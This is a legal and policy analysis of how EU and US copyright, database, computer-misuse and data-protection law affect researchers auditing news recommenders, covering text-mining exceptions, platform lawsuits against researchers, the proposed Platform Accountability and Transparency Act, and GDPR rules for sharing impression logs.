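European researchers may not break a technical lock that prevents text and data mining, but member states must ensure that rightsholders provide a way to use the exception. In the US, a researcher with an exemption may break the lock but cannot demand the publisher's help. In Germany, a researcher with lawful access can sue for the means to make the copies. Under older research exceptions, the duty to provide access does not apply when a publisher offers its works on demand under a contract, as most online archives do. The Copyright Directive removed this limit for mining.

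Publishers may still protect the security and integrity of their systems, but only as far as necessary. They will presumably defend many download limits on this ground, and a researcher who disagrees may have to go to court, which would delay the project.

### The database right

The EU also has a property right in databases that the United States lacks. Under the Database Directive of 1996, whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. The right applies even if the contents are plain facts. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment starts a new term. Only makers based in the EU qualify, so an American aggregator would have to claim it through a European company.

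The Court of Justice narrowed the database right in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004). The racing board had spent heavily on its database of runners and riders, but the court counted only investment in collecting, checking or presenting existing data, not money spent creating data.

A newspaper therefore cannot rely on its journalists' salaries, but it probably can rely on the cost of scanning, checking and indexing a century of back issues. An aggregator has a better claim to its collection because it gathers other companies' articles. Copying 50,000 articles from an archive of 5 million would take only 1%, which may not be a substantial part, but repeated and systematic copying of small parts can also infringe.

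The impression log is a harder case. The recommender generates much of it by choosing stories, which is similar to the racing board creating its own lists. The firm could reply that its software also records how readers behave, and that the firm pays to clean and organise the results. The case law does not settle which description is right.

Article 3 makes the dispute less important because it lets research organisations extract data from protected databases as well as copy articles. It does not cover republishing the data. In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), the Court of Justice ruled that extraction or reuse infringes only if it threatens the database maker's chance of recovering its investment. A university that publishes percentages from a log is unlikely to threaten that investment, but one that posts the whole log online might.

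### Auditing 50,000 articles

Suppose a German university audits a news aggregator. Over six months, its test accounts record 50,000 articles that the recommender promoted, and the researchers want to use software to label each article's viewpoint. Of these articles, 38,000 are free on publishers' websites, 9,000 are in a newspaper archive to which the university library subscribes, and 3,000 are behind paywalls for which the library has no subscription.

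Article 7 makes a contract term that forbids mining unenforceable, but a ban on accounts in false names has a different purpose, so the aggregator can probably still enforce it against test accounts. The aggregator could also argue that a researcher who gives a false name does not have lawful access.

Article 3 covers copying the 38,000 free articles, including those from publishers that have opted out of mining. It also covers the 9,000 in the archive, even if the library's licence forbids mining. But some academic publishers cap downloads at 100 articles a day, and under a similar cap, the team would need three months to copy the 9,000.

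The exception does not allow the team to bypass the other paywalls. Leaving out the 3,000 articles behind them would shrink the sample by only 6%, but it could skew the results if the paywalled newspapers lean the same way politically. The university could buy subscriptions, or the team could label those stories from the headlines and summaries that the app shows.

Article 3 permits researchers to label the articles because labelling is itself text and data mining. The researchers may also read some of the articles to give the software examples, and European law has no equivalent of the American rule on when they may view the texts.

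Training a language model on the articles is riskier. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics that its models had memorised. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's official law database, the court applied Germany's general mining exception to the copies made while assembling training material, but not to the training itself. Szpunar's opinion supports the opposite view. An auditor's model that outputs only a label and cannot reproduce an article is much less likely to cause legal trouble than one that reproduces lyrics.

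The university may keep its copies so that it or others can verify the results, as long as it stores them securely. It is less clear whether it may share them with a partner university, because Article 3 is an exception only to the right to make copies, and giving others access may also involve the separate right to make works available to the public. Senftleben and colleagues consider this unsettled. German law allows non-commercial researchers to share the collection with a defined group for joint research, and with individual reviewers checking the quality of the research, until the joint research or review ends. A partner in another member state would have to check its own country's rules.

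The team can publish its labels with links to the articles, much as LAION published links and descriptions without the images, but it may not publish the articles themselves. The GDPR still applies to any named readers' comments or volunteers' reading histories in the collection. Article 3 does not require the aggregator to release its impression log.

### The case for a general research exemption

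Martin Senftleben, the first author of the IViR study, thinks an exception for one research method is too narrow. He argues for a general research exception in *Reconciling EU Copyright Protection With the Right to Research* (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

The Information Society Directive of 2001 contains a broader research exception, but member states may choose whether to adopt it. It permits use for the "sole purpose of illustration for teaching or scientific research", and countries disagree about whether research must also involve illustration. The purpose must be non-commercial, so it can be unclear whether the exception applies when a university works with a company. A publisher that offers its works on demand can also exclude research by contract.

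Senftleben would replace this with an exception that every member state must adopt and that covers research by any method. Among other changes, he would:

- drop the non-commercial requirement, to make room for partnerships with companies;
- make contract terms that conflict with the exception unenforceable;
- let a research consortium rely on one partner's lawful access;
- let researchers break technical locks if rightsholders fail to make the exception work.

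His argument starts from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects intellectual property but also freedom of information and scientific research. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that copyright exceptions serving freedom of expression and information give users rights of their own. It also held that judges must balance these rights within copyright law and cannot create new exceptions directly from the Charter. The reformers conclude that legislators have to write exceptions that researchers can use in practice. Senftleben and colleagues call exceptions with overly demanding conditions "mere cosmetics" and suggest that the current rules may be unconstitutional, though no court has ruled that they are.

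In a 2023 survey, 81% of 500 research organisations favoured introducing a general research exemption. About 40% of those that answered a question on industry partnerships said that, at least once every six months, their researchers avoided using protected material because of such partnerships. The organisations' support for an exemption is unsurprising because they would probably benefit from it, and 86% of commercial scientific publishers opposed it. News publishers, which would rather sell licences for such uses, were not surveyed.

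Four in five researchers also reported that a lack of subscriptions created barriers. This is mostly a funding problem, and Senftleben's exemption would leave much of it in place because it still requires lawful access. Audits would gain most from the right to bypass technical locks and from clear protection for copies that people analyse by hand.

### Proposals to limit liability

Researchers fear misreading even a good copyright exception. Copyright liability in Europe does not depend on fault, so a university can infringe even if it honestly believes an exception applies. Senftleben and colleagues interviewed 20 people from universities, libraries and similar institutions about ways to reduce this risk. Most of the options they discuss would make the law clearer or contracts fairer, but two would limit liability or the damages a court can award.

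They recommend a liability privilege for staff of research, educational and cultural heritage institutions who act within their job and in good faith, and who can show that they took enough care. The privilege would cover copyright infringement and breaches of complicated licences, and the institution itself would be protected only if it had sound procedures. This comes closest to a safe harbour of all the European copyright proposals. American law already gives narrower protection. Courts cannot award statutory damages, which need no proof of loss, against employees of a non-profit university who reasonably believed that their copying was fair use. The university can still face other remedies, such as an injunction.

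Most interviewees thought the privilege could help, but many worried about how they would prove diligence. One said this might be unworkable in a large digitisation project if each work needed its own proof. An audit of 50,000 articles would raise the same problem. The study proposes linking the privilege to official guidelines or an advisory body's opinions. A team that followed an approved protocol for collecting articles would then not have to defend each copy separately.

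The IViR study also considers a cap on damages but does not recommend it. The cap could be a fixed sum, a share of the project's budget or a reasonable licence fee, and an institution that agreed to mediation could have its liability reduced further. Only one interviewee was clearly in favour. Others feared that publishers would stop trusting institutions that had asked for a cap, and one said that "any fine is too high" for a public body. The study concludes that a cap would only reduce the payment, while institutions also fear being found in the wrong.

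### The 2026 copyright review

The Copyright Directive required the European Commission to review it no earlier than 7 June 2026. In September EU policymakers were examining whether the copyright rules needed reform because of AI, and Preiss reported that the LAION case could influence the outcome. Reform aimed at AI could also restrict auditors, because Articles 3 and 4 share one definition of mining. If legislators narrowed that definition to restrain AI developers, they would also reduce what universities may do.

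The planned European Research Area Act is another possible route to reform. In 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked her research commissioner to prepare it, to help researchers, knowledge and technology move freely around the EU. Senftleben and colleagues propose that an international research project should follow the copyright exceptions of the country where its lead institution is based, a rule that would suit such a law. A French university could then share an audit with German and Polish partners without checking three sets of exceptions.

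## Immunity for researchers who collect data without consent

Even if no publisher can sue an auditor for copying articles, the company that runs the recommender can still sue for breach of its terms of service. A group of American free-speech lawyers, academics and journalists thinks the company should lose that power when the research serves the public. A company that can forbid an audit can also choose its auditors, and it has reason to prefer those who won't embarrass it. Most platforms ban everyone from scraping or using false names, so a researcher who wants to do either has to ask the company under investigation for an exemption.

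American law already accepts a similar deception offline. Fair-housing groups send black and white testers to ask about the same flat and compare the answers. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a black tester could sue an agent who lied to her about vacancies, even if she never meant to rent. An auditor does much the same thing by creating test accounts for two fictional readers who differ in one respect and comparing the news each gets.

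### The proposal to Facebook

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, wrote to Facebook on 6 August 2018 on behalf of five journalists and researchers. It asked the company to add a safe harbour to its terms of service and supplied a draft. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Knight Institute’s Facebook ‘safe harbor’ proposal showcases need for comprehensive CFAA reform*, the draft covered scraping and test accounts, including accounts for fictional users, and included strong privacy protections for real users.

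When the Columbia Journalism Review published *Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook’s rules?* (2018), Facebook had recently asked the news site Gizmodo to shut down a tool that let people track whom Facebook suggested to them as friends. The tool was a small audit of a recommender, run with its users' consent. But Facebook had reason to be nervous. The article pointed out that automated harvesting and fake accounts were behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the Russian "troll farm".

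More than 200 researchers signed a letter of support the following June (Knight First Amendment Institute, *More than 200 Researchers Support Knight Institute Call to Facilitate Research*, 2019). Facebook did not adopt the proposal. Even if it had, the promise would have bound only Facebook, which could have withdrawn it by changing its terms. In a 2022 white paper, the Institute asked Congress to enact the safe harbour instead. It reported that journalists and researchers had weakened their investigations to comply with platforms' terms, and had abandoned some important projects.

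### Two projects that Facebook opposed

By then there were two well-known examples, and both collected data from volunteers who had agreed to take part.

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the Ad Observatory at New York University. Their volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them and its explanation for showing each one. The researchers could then check how advertisers had targeted political adverts and which of those adverts Facebook had failed to label as political. In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to stop collecting data and delete what they had. They refused, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook closed their personal accounts. This cut them off from Facebook's archive of political adverts and from CrowdTangle, a tool it owned for tracking popular posts.

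Facebook objected that the extension also collected information about people who had not installed it. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Facebook also said it had acted in line with the privacy programme required by its 2019 settlement with the FTC. Two days later Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

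AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, was running a similar project on Instagram, which Facebook owns. About 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that recorded which posts appeared in their feeds, so that AlgorithmWatch could compare them with everything posted by the accounts the volunteers followed. In 2020 it reported that pictures of people in swimwear or underwear were more likely to reach the top of the feed than other pictures from the same accounts. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Instagram's terms and that it breached the GDPR by collecting posts from people who had not agreed to take part. Facebook mentioned a "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat, ended the project in July and deleted the data. Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue.

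AlgorithmWatch's case supports the Knight Institute's argument better than NYU's does, because AlgorithmWatch gave up before anyone had filed a claim. A small non-profit cannot easily afford to litigate whether a company with Facebook's budget is right about the GDPR. In NYU's case, the damage came from the closed accounts, which immunity from lawsuits would not have reopened.

### What the courts have settled about computer misuse

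When the Knight Institute wrote to Facebook, researchers feared that breaking a website's terms might be a federal crime. Three cases have since made criminal liability much less likely.

- In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fictitious job-seekers and test whether employment websites discriminated by race or sex. A federal judge in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service did not violate the CFAA, the main US computer-misuse statute. He then dismissed the case as moot, so he never decided whether the First Amendment protects such research.
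- In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers can close the gate, or whether a contract can too.
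- In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn had sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court held that scraping pages open to everyone probably did not count as access "without authorization", even after the letter.

Facebook's cease-and-desist letter to Power Ventures had more legal effect because Power Ventures was accessing users' password-protected accounts. An auditor who scrapes a newspaper's open front page is therefore fairly safe from liability under the CFAA, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, but one who logs in to a social feed after receiving such a letter is not.

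None of these rulings protects anyone from a contract claim. Later in 2022 a judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using contractors who viewed profiles under false identities. The parties settled, with a judgment of $500,000 against hiQ and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. hiQ was a business and had agreed to LinkedIn's terms, so a court might treat a university more leniently. But auditors also need false identities when they want to compare the recommendations that invented readers receive.

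### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023 over its reports that X tolerated hate speech and disinformation. CCDH had scraped public posts. X also accused it of using another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a company that analyses social-media data for paying customers. X said the reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising revenue.

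Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024. Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* quotes him saying the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". A company that loses advertisers because of a report usually sues for defamation, and has to prove that the report was false. X had not sued for defamation, and Breyer would not let it recover the same losses through a contract claim. The CFAA claim failed because the statute compensates for technological harm such as damaged files, not for lost advertising. The Knight First Amendment Institute and three civil-liberties groups had argued in a brief that companies should not use contract claims to punish criticism, according to the Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

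X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was still pending at the end of 2025. Even if CCDH wins again, Breyer's decision will help auditors less than its tone suggests. X lost mainly because of the damages it asked for, and Breyer did not rule that researchers may ignore a platform's terms. A platform that sued only for an order to stop the scraping would be harder to defeat.

### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

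A statute could settle the question of immunity in advance. Nadine Farid Johnson, the Knight Institute's policy director, told a Senate hearing in March 2026 that the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) included a modified version of the institute's proposal (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the current version of the bill with Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, on 1 December 2025.

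PATA would protect researchers who collect data themselves and make the largest platforms release internal data to approved projects. The protection for researchers was very broad in the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023). In 2025 Coons drafted a narrower version as an amendment to a child-protection bill, printed as the U.S. Senate's *Establishing a Safe Harbor for Research on Platforms*. PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* summarizes the current bill and describes the narrower kind of protection, against lawsuits by platforms over publicly available information.

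| | 2023 bill | 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who cannot sue or prosecute | Anyone, including prosecutors | The platform and its owner or operator |
| Services covered | Mainly user-made content and ads, with at least 50 million monthly US users | Mainly a forum for user-made content, of any size |
| Methods covered | Automated collection; data donated with the user's explicit consent; research accounts | Automated collection, including by browser extension; research accounts |
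| Information covered | Public information, even behind a login; ads; anything else the FTC adds | Public information, including what the platform recommends to a person or research account; ads |
| Who writes the detailed rules | FTC, within a year | Commerce Department, within 180 days |

#### Who and what the safe harbour covers

Neither text requires a university post or prior approval. Anyone whose project aims "to inform the general public about matters of public concern" qualifies, so a newspaper or campaign group can get the same protection as a professor. The American text-mining exemption, by contrast, covers only people at non-profit universities and colleges.

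The 2025 wording suits recommender audits well because it expressly covers public information that the platform has "recommended, targeted, or otherwise amplified" to a research account. A post counts as public if any member of the public could log in to see it, even for a fee. It doesn't count if the person it concerns has restricted it to a particular audience or left on a default setting that does so. The extension would have to leave out friends' private posts that appear among the news stories in a volunteer's feed.

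The definition of a platform is a bigger problem for news research. It covers Facebook, YouTube and X, but not a newspaper's app or Apple News, because neither is predominantly a forum for user-made content. So this safe harbour would protect audits of social platforms but add no protection for audits of publishers and aggregators.

#### Privacy duties

Under the amendment, a researcher must take reasonable measures to:

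- avoid collecting or keeping identifying information that the project doesn't need;
- prevent theft and accidental disclosure;
- make sure nobody uses the data for anything except informing the public;
- restrict publication of anything that identifies a person, except advertisers in connection with their adverts, public figures, and adults who have expressly consented.

A research account may exist only for the project and only as long as the project needs it. To qualify under the 2023 bill, researchers also had to take reasonable measures to avoid misleading users and could not materially burden the platform's systems. The amendment leaves those two points to the Commerce Department's rules. It would also bar officials investigating an individual from forcing a researcher to hand over information about that person.

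The condition on use could cause trouble for groups that both study a platform and campaign against it. X accused CCDH of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. If CCDH had relied on the amendment, X could have argued that pressing advertisers to leave is a different purpose from informing the public. CCDH might well have won, since advertisers are part of the public, but it would have had to litigate the point. The clause would not have covered the Brandwatch login, because Brandwatch's service is not the part of X that users see.

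#### Which claims would survive

As written, the 2023 text would have stopped nearly every claim in this area, because it barred both civil claims and criminal liability for collecting covered information. It would have blocked a newspaper's copyright claim over articles that an auditor copied from a Facebook feed, and a prosecutor's fraud charge over an account set up for an invented reader.

The 2025 text bars claims only by the platform. It would block the platform's suits for breach of contract and under section 1201, which is more than the Copyright Office's exemptions can do. The amendment also provides that properly conducted collection is not by itself unauthorised access. The newspaper could still sue for copyright infringement, and people in the dataset could still bring privacy claims. The fraud risk that Xiao and colleagues identified would also remain, because a criminal charge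 isn't a claim by the platform.

Some of this narrowing is reasonable. A user whose health problems end up in a leaked research file should be able to sue, and a platform's misuse of its terms doesn't seem a good reason to take that right away. The exposure to fraud law is harder to justify, since the amendment allows research accounts, which are meant to hide from the platform who runs them.

#### Data from inside the platform

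The second route is an access right. In the 2023 text, a researcher at a US university or non-profit applies to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which judges the project's scientific merit and decides what data it needs. The FTC sets the privacy and security safeguards. Unless the project is exempt, an ethics board must approve it, and the research must be non-commercial and in the public interest. The researcher cannot ask for private messages, biometric data or precise locations. An impression log is not on that list, so an auditor could request one if the NSF agreed it was necessary and would not unduly burden the platform.

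Once the FTC and NSF approve a project, the platform must supply the data. It can appeal by arguing that it cannot provide the data, that releasing it would create serious security or privacy risks, or that the safeguards are too weak. If the platform fails to deliver, the researcher can ask a court to order it to. An earlier version had a harsher penalty, according to a summary from Senator Chris Coons's office. A platform that withheld data could have lost its protection under Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, if the failure had contributed to the harm at issue in a lawsuit. The 2023 text dropped this penalty, but Farid Johnson said at the 2026 hearing that Congress could make Section 230 protection depend on transparency.

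A platform that complies also gets a safe harbour from claims under state or federal law "arising solely from the release" of the data to an approved researcher. A reader could not sue Facebook merely for handing over their reading history under the programme. But the word "solely" leaves room for a claim about something the data reveals, such as a recommender that treated the reader unlawfully.

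Researchers have less protection. They may face civil and criminal enforcement if they violate the safeguards, even negligently. They must also let the FTC review their work before publication, to check that it exposes no personal information or trade secrets. The summary of the current bill in PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* lists this review among the bill's legal difficulties. A platform is likely to regard the weights in its ranking formula as a trade secret, and an audit of its news feed may uncover those weights. The FTC is also an awkward reviewer. In 2025 it demanded records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had criticised X, and a federal judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for the group's reporting.

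The current bill keeps the main parts of this programme, according to PolicyRisk. It would also require platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users to publish information about their recommenders at least every six months, and to keep a public archive of posts that reach more than 10,000 people. The archive would show which news stories spread widely, but not which readers saw them or what other readers saw instead.

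#### Its standing in Congress

PATA has bipartisan support but has made very little progress. The 2023 version had five co-sponsors, three of them Republicans. The current version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Coons introduced it. Pennsylvania Republican David McCormick joined Cassidy as a co-sponsor in January 2026. By late August the bill had not left committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

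Mozilla, the American Psychological Association and the Anti-Defamation League back the Coons-Cassidy transparency bill, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). The child-protection bill that Coons wanted to amend got further, clearing the Judiciary Committee in June 2025, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senate Committee Unanimously Advances Hawley, Durbin Bill Stopping Child Sex Abuse Materials* (2025). That may be why Coons tried to attach the safe harbour to it, and why the amendment mentions accounts that imitate minors.

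### A similar proposal for AI testing

People who test AI systems have asked for much the same protection. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, noted that AI companies' terms forbid many of the things a tester has to do, such as trying to make a chatbot produce harmful text. Companies enforce those terms by suspending accounts. They ask companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Outside bodies such as universities could decide who qualifies, and suspended researchers could appeal, to stop companies from favouring friendly researchers.

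In 2024, the Register of Copyrights refused an exemption for AI research, partly because it would not stop companies from closing accounts. The technical safe harbour addresses that objection, but the Knight Institute's statutory model lacks one.

Some companies have since moved towards the proposal. HackerOne, which runs schemes that reward people for reporting software flaws, published a standard promise for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is broader. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results, if the evaluators meet conditions on matters such as user data and how they report flaws. OpenAI,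 Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, though, and the companies set the criteria for evaluators who apply for access. It also covers only the most capable AI models, so it doesn't protect auditors of ordinary news feeds.

### Closed accounts and missing logs

Neither the 2023 bill nor the 2025 amendment stops a platform from closing a research account. The 2023 bill forbids platforms from cutting off approved researchers without good reason, but this protects only their access to the internal data they receive under the NSF programme. If X finds 200 fake reader accounts in the middle of an election study, it can delete them all, and the team will lose its study even if it is immune from being sued.

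Congress could forbid such closures, but this would be hard to do well. Platforms delete enormous numbers of fake accounts, and an auditor's look much like a spammer's. Researchers could register their accounts with the platform so that it left them alone, but it would then know which accounts to treat well, and the audit would no longer show what ordinary readers get. An independent body could instead hold the list and step in after a closure. The accounts would stay secret until the platform found them, but the election might be over before they were restored.

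Browser extensions are the hardest of the three methods for a platform to stop, because the volunteers who use them are real customers. But an extension records only what appears on its volunteer's screen. It can't record which stories the recommender evaluated and rejected, or what it showed to people who did not volunteer. Immunity does not entitle a researcher to the platform's own impression log, which is why PATA needs its second route.

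### Lawsuits over publication, and lawsuits abroad

The safe harbour protects only the collection of data, but the most expensive disputes have been about publication. In November 2023 Media Matters reported that X had placed big companies' adverts beside pro-Nazi posts. Media Matters had used an account that followed extremists and large brands, and had repeatedly refreshed its feed. X sued in Texas, claiming that the report misrepresented what ordinary users see and interfered with its advertising contracts. Those claims concern what Media Matters told the public, so a rule that covers only collection would not stop them.

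X also sued in Ireland and Singapore. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit overturned an order that had blocked those cases, because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars. The owner of a global platform can easily have a choice of countries in which to sue over an audit, and an Irish court would not have to apply an American safe harbour. For the same reason, PATA could not have helped AlgorithmWatch, whose main worry was European data protection law.

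### Visa restrictions on people who study platforms

Governments can retaliate too. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners whom he held responsible for censoring speech in the United States. On 23 December the State Department applied them to five Europeans:

- Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH;
- Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation;
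- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who lead HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse;
- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act.

Rubio said they had led efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American viewpoints. Breton was a regulator, and the other four both campaign and do research, so the list doesn't show that the government would exclude someone merely for running test accounts. But campaigners carry out many of the well-known audits, and a foreign postdoc at an American university may not want to risk doing one when it's unclear what the State Department would penalise. A safe harbour against platforms wouldn't help, because the government can refuse or cancel a visa without a lawsuit.

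Ahmed is British but lives in Washington as a permanent resident, with an American wife and child. He sued the day after the announcement, and on 25 December a federal judge in New York temporarily barred officials from arresting or detaining him. In 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study platforms, brought a wider challenge to the policy, with the Knight Institute among its lawyers. The coalition argues that the First Amendment bars the government from excluding or deporting people for this kind of work.

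## Protecting firms that share data voluntarily

Some people who study news recommenders think that firms withhold their impression logs mainly because releasing them is legally risky, and that the law should therefore protect firms as well as researchers.

Firms have reason to be nervous about sharing data. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 customers, with the names removed, and offered a prize for a better recommender. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas, found that someone who knew eight of a customer's ratings, and roughly when the customer had given them, could nearly always pick out that customer's record, even if two of the eight ratings were wrong. Customers sued, and in 2010 Netflix settled the case and cancelled a second contest.

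In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion after a Cambridge University psychologist used a quiz app to harvest the data that reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. A newspaper that gives its logs to a university takes on a smaller version of the same risk, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

### The Dagstuhl manifesto

In the Dagstuhl manifesto, Bernstein and 21 colleagues from computer science, social science and law applied this reasoning to news. One of their five recommendations was to "create a safe harbor for academic research with industry data". The data they wanted from news organisations included records of what readers had seen, clicked and commented on.

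Much of that is personal data, so the group turned to Article 40 of the GDPR, which lets an industry write a code of conduct that applies the regulation's general rules to its own work. A data protection authority can then approve the code. The group wanted platforms and researchers to draft one together, setting out lawful ways to share data and who is responsible for what. It also wanted a set procedure for sensitive data, which researchers may need to check how a recommender treats minorities.

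A code also suited the group's members, who preferred self-regulation for public communication because they wanted to protect freedom of speech, and who opposed extending broadcasting's diversity rules to online news. They accepted that platforms would also have to rethink their policies on contracts and trade secrets, which a GDPR code cannot change.

An Article 40 GDPR code does not remove any liability, so the term "safe harbour" is too strong for this proposal. The code's value to a firm depends on how well it helps the firm follow the underlying rules.

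### How the GDPR applies to a shared log

Suppose a newspaper wants to give a university six months of impression logs covering 200,000 subscribers, with a random code in place of each name. The fullest official account of the rules is *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted the guidelines as a draft in April 2026 and took comments until 25 June.

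#### Who is responsible

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The newspaper is the controller of the log it keeps to run its app. If the university chooses its own research questions and receives a copy, it becomes the controller of that copy. The newspaper is still responsible for its decision to share the data.

If the firm and the researchers design the study together, they are probably joint controllers. They must then agree who does what, and a reader harmed by a breach can claim the full damages from either. The Dagstuhl group proposed a joint laboratory with industry, which could easily create this shared liability.

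The newspaper could instead keep the log and run the university's analysis itself. In a similar example from the EDPB, a business school pays a loyalty-card company to analyse shoppers' purchases. The school is a controller even though it never sees the records, so it must still tell shoppers what is happening to their data.

Random codes do not free the newspaper from the GDPR, because it can match them to its subscribers. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling could spare the university some GDPR duties.

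#### The lawful basis

Each controller needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 GDPR, such as consent. Readers who let the newspaper personalise their front page did not agree to research, so the newspaper would have to ask them again or find another ground.

The most likely alternative is legitimate interest. The newspaper must show that the research serves a real interest, that the research needs the data, and that readers' interests do not outweigh the interest it serves. That interest can be the university's, since Article 6 GDPR also covers third parties' interests. According to the EDPB, research often carries significant weight in this balance, but the newspaper must also consider what its readers would reasonably expect. Safeguards help its case only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

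A public university generally cannot use this ground for its official tasks. It relies instead on the public interest ground, which requires a law that makes research one of its tasks.

#### Research as a compatible use

The GDPR normally stops a firm from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. The newspaper collected its log to personalise an app, and an audit is a different purpose. But Article 5 presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose. The EDPB applies this presumption when one controller gives data to another for research, so neither the newspaper nor the university has to do the usual compatibility test.

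This presumption is the closest thing in the GDPR to a safe harbour for sharing research data, because it completely removes one objection. Others remain, and in a factsheet on the guidelines, the EDPB (2026) reminds controllers that they still need a lawful basis and suitable safeguards.

The presumption also applies only to genuine research. The EDPB lists six signs of it:

- The researchers follow a systematic method.
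- They keep to the ethical standards of their field.
- Others can check the results, and the researchers share them.
- The researchers are independent and qualified.
- The work aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing.
- It could contribute something to science or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

A project with all six counts as research unless someone shows otherwise, while a project that lacks some of them has to justify itself. A university audit should pass easily. Proven experience can replace a doctorate, but a campaign group might still have to defend its independence. A newspaper that studies its own readers only to sell more subscriptions would probably fail, like the retailer in an EDPB example who analyses customers to plan marketing.

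Researchers' independence includes the freedom to publish. If a newspaper demands a veto over the findings, the project looks less like research, which weakens the newspaper's legal case for transferring the data.

#### Reading habits as sensitive data

Article 9 GDPR generally bans the use of data that reveals a person's political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, or from which someone could deduce them. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that records of visits to websites on such subjects can fall under this ban, and that visiting a website does not make the information public.

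Six months of clicks can reveal a reader's politics, which some auditors need to infer. A team studying whether left-wing and right-wing readers get different news, for example, has to work out each reader's political leaning.

For sensitive data, the newspaper and the university each need an exception in Article 9 GDPR in addition to their legitimate interest. This could be readers' explicit consent, or an EU or national law that permits the use for research.

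#### What national law must add

The research exception for sensitive data applies only through another law, which must be proportionate and protect the people concerned. Germany's data protection act, for example, allows research on sensitive data without consent if the data is necessary for the research and the interest in doing the research substantially outweighs the person's interest in preventing it. The EDPB lists provisions in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden too, but warns that it has not reviewed them.

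These laws make cross-border audits harder, because a Danish newspaper and a German university may each have to satisfy their own country's rules for the same log. Legislators also tend to write research exceptions for researchers, and it may be unclear whether a given exception covers a newspaper that only supplies the data.

National law also gives public universities their lawful basis for processing personal data. It can let researchers refuse some requests from readers, such as a request to see the data held about them, if granting the request would seriously damage the research.

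#### Telling readers

The newspaper must tell its readers about the new use before it starts, early enough for them to consider it and object. The university must also inform them, but Article 14 GDPR excuses it from contacting them individually if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously harm the research.

The newspaper cannot rely on those exemptions, because it collected the data from readers itself and a different article applies. It also has 200,000 email addresses. The EDPB suggests that the firm and the researchers work together to notify people, so the newspaper could send the university's notice with its own. For readers without accounts, it could post a notice on its website. The EDPB warns firms not to delete contact details if they expect to use the data for research later.

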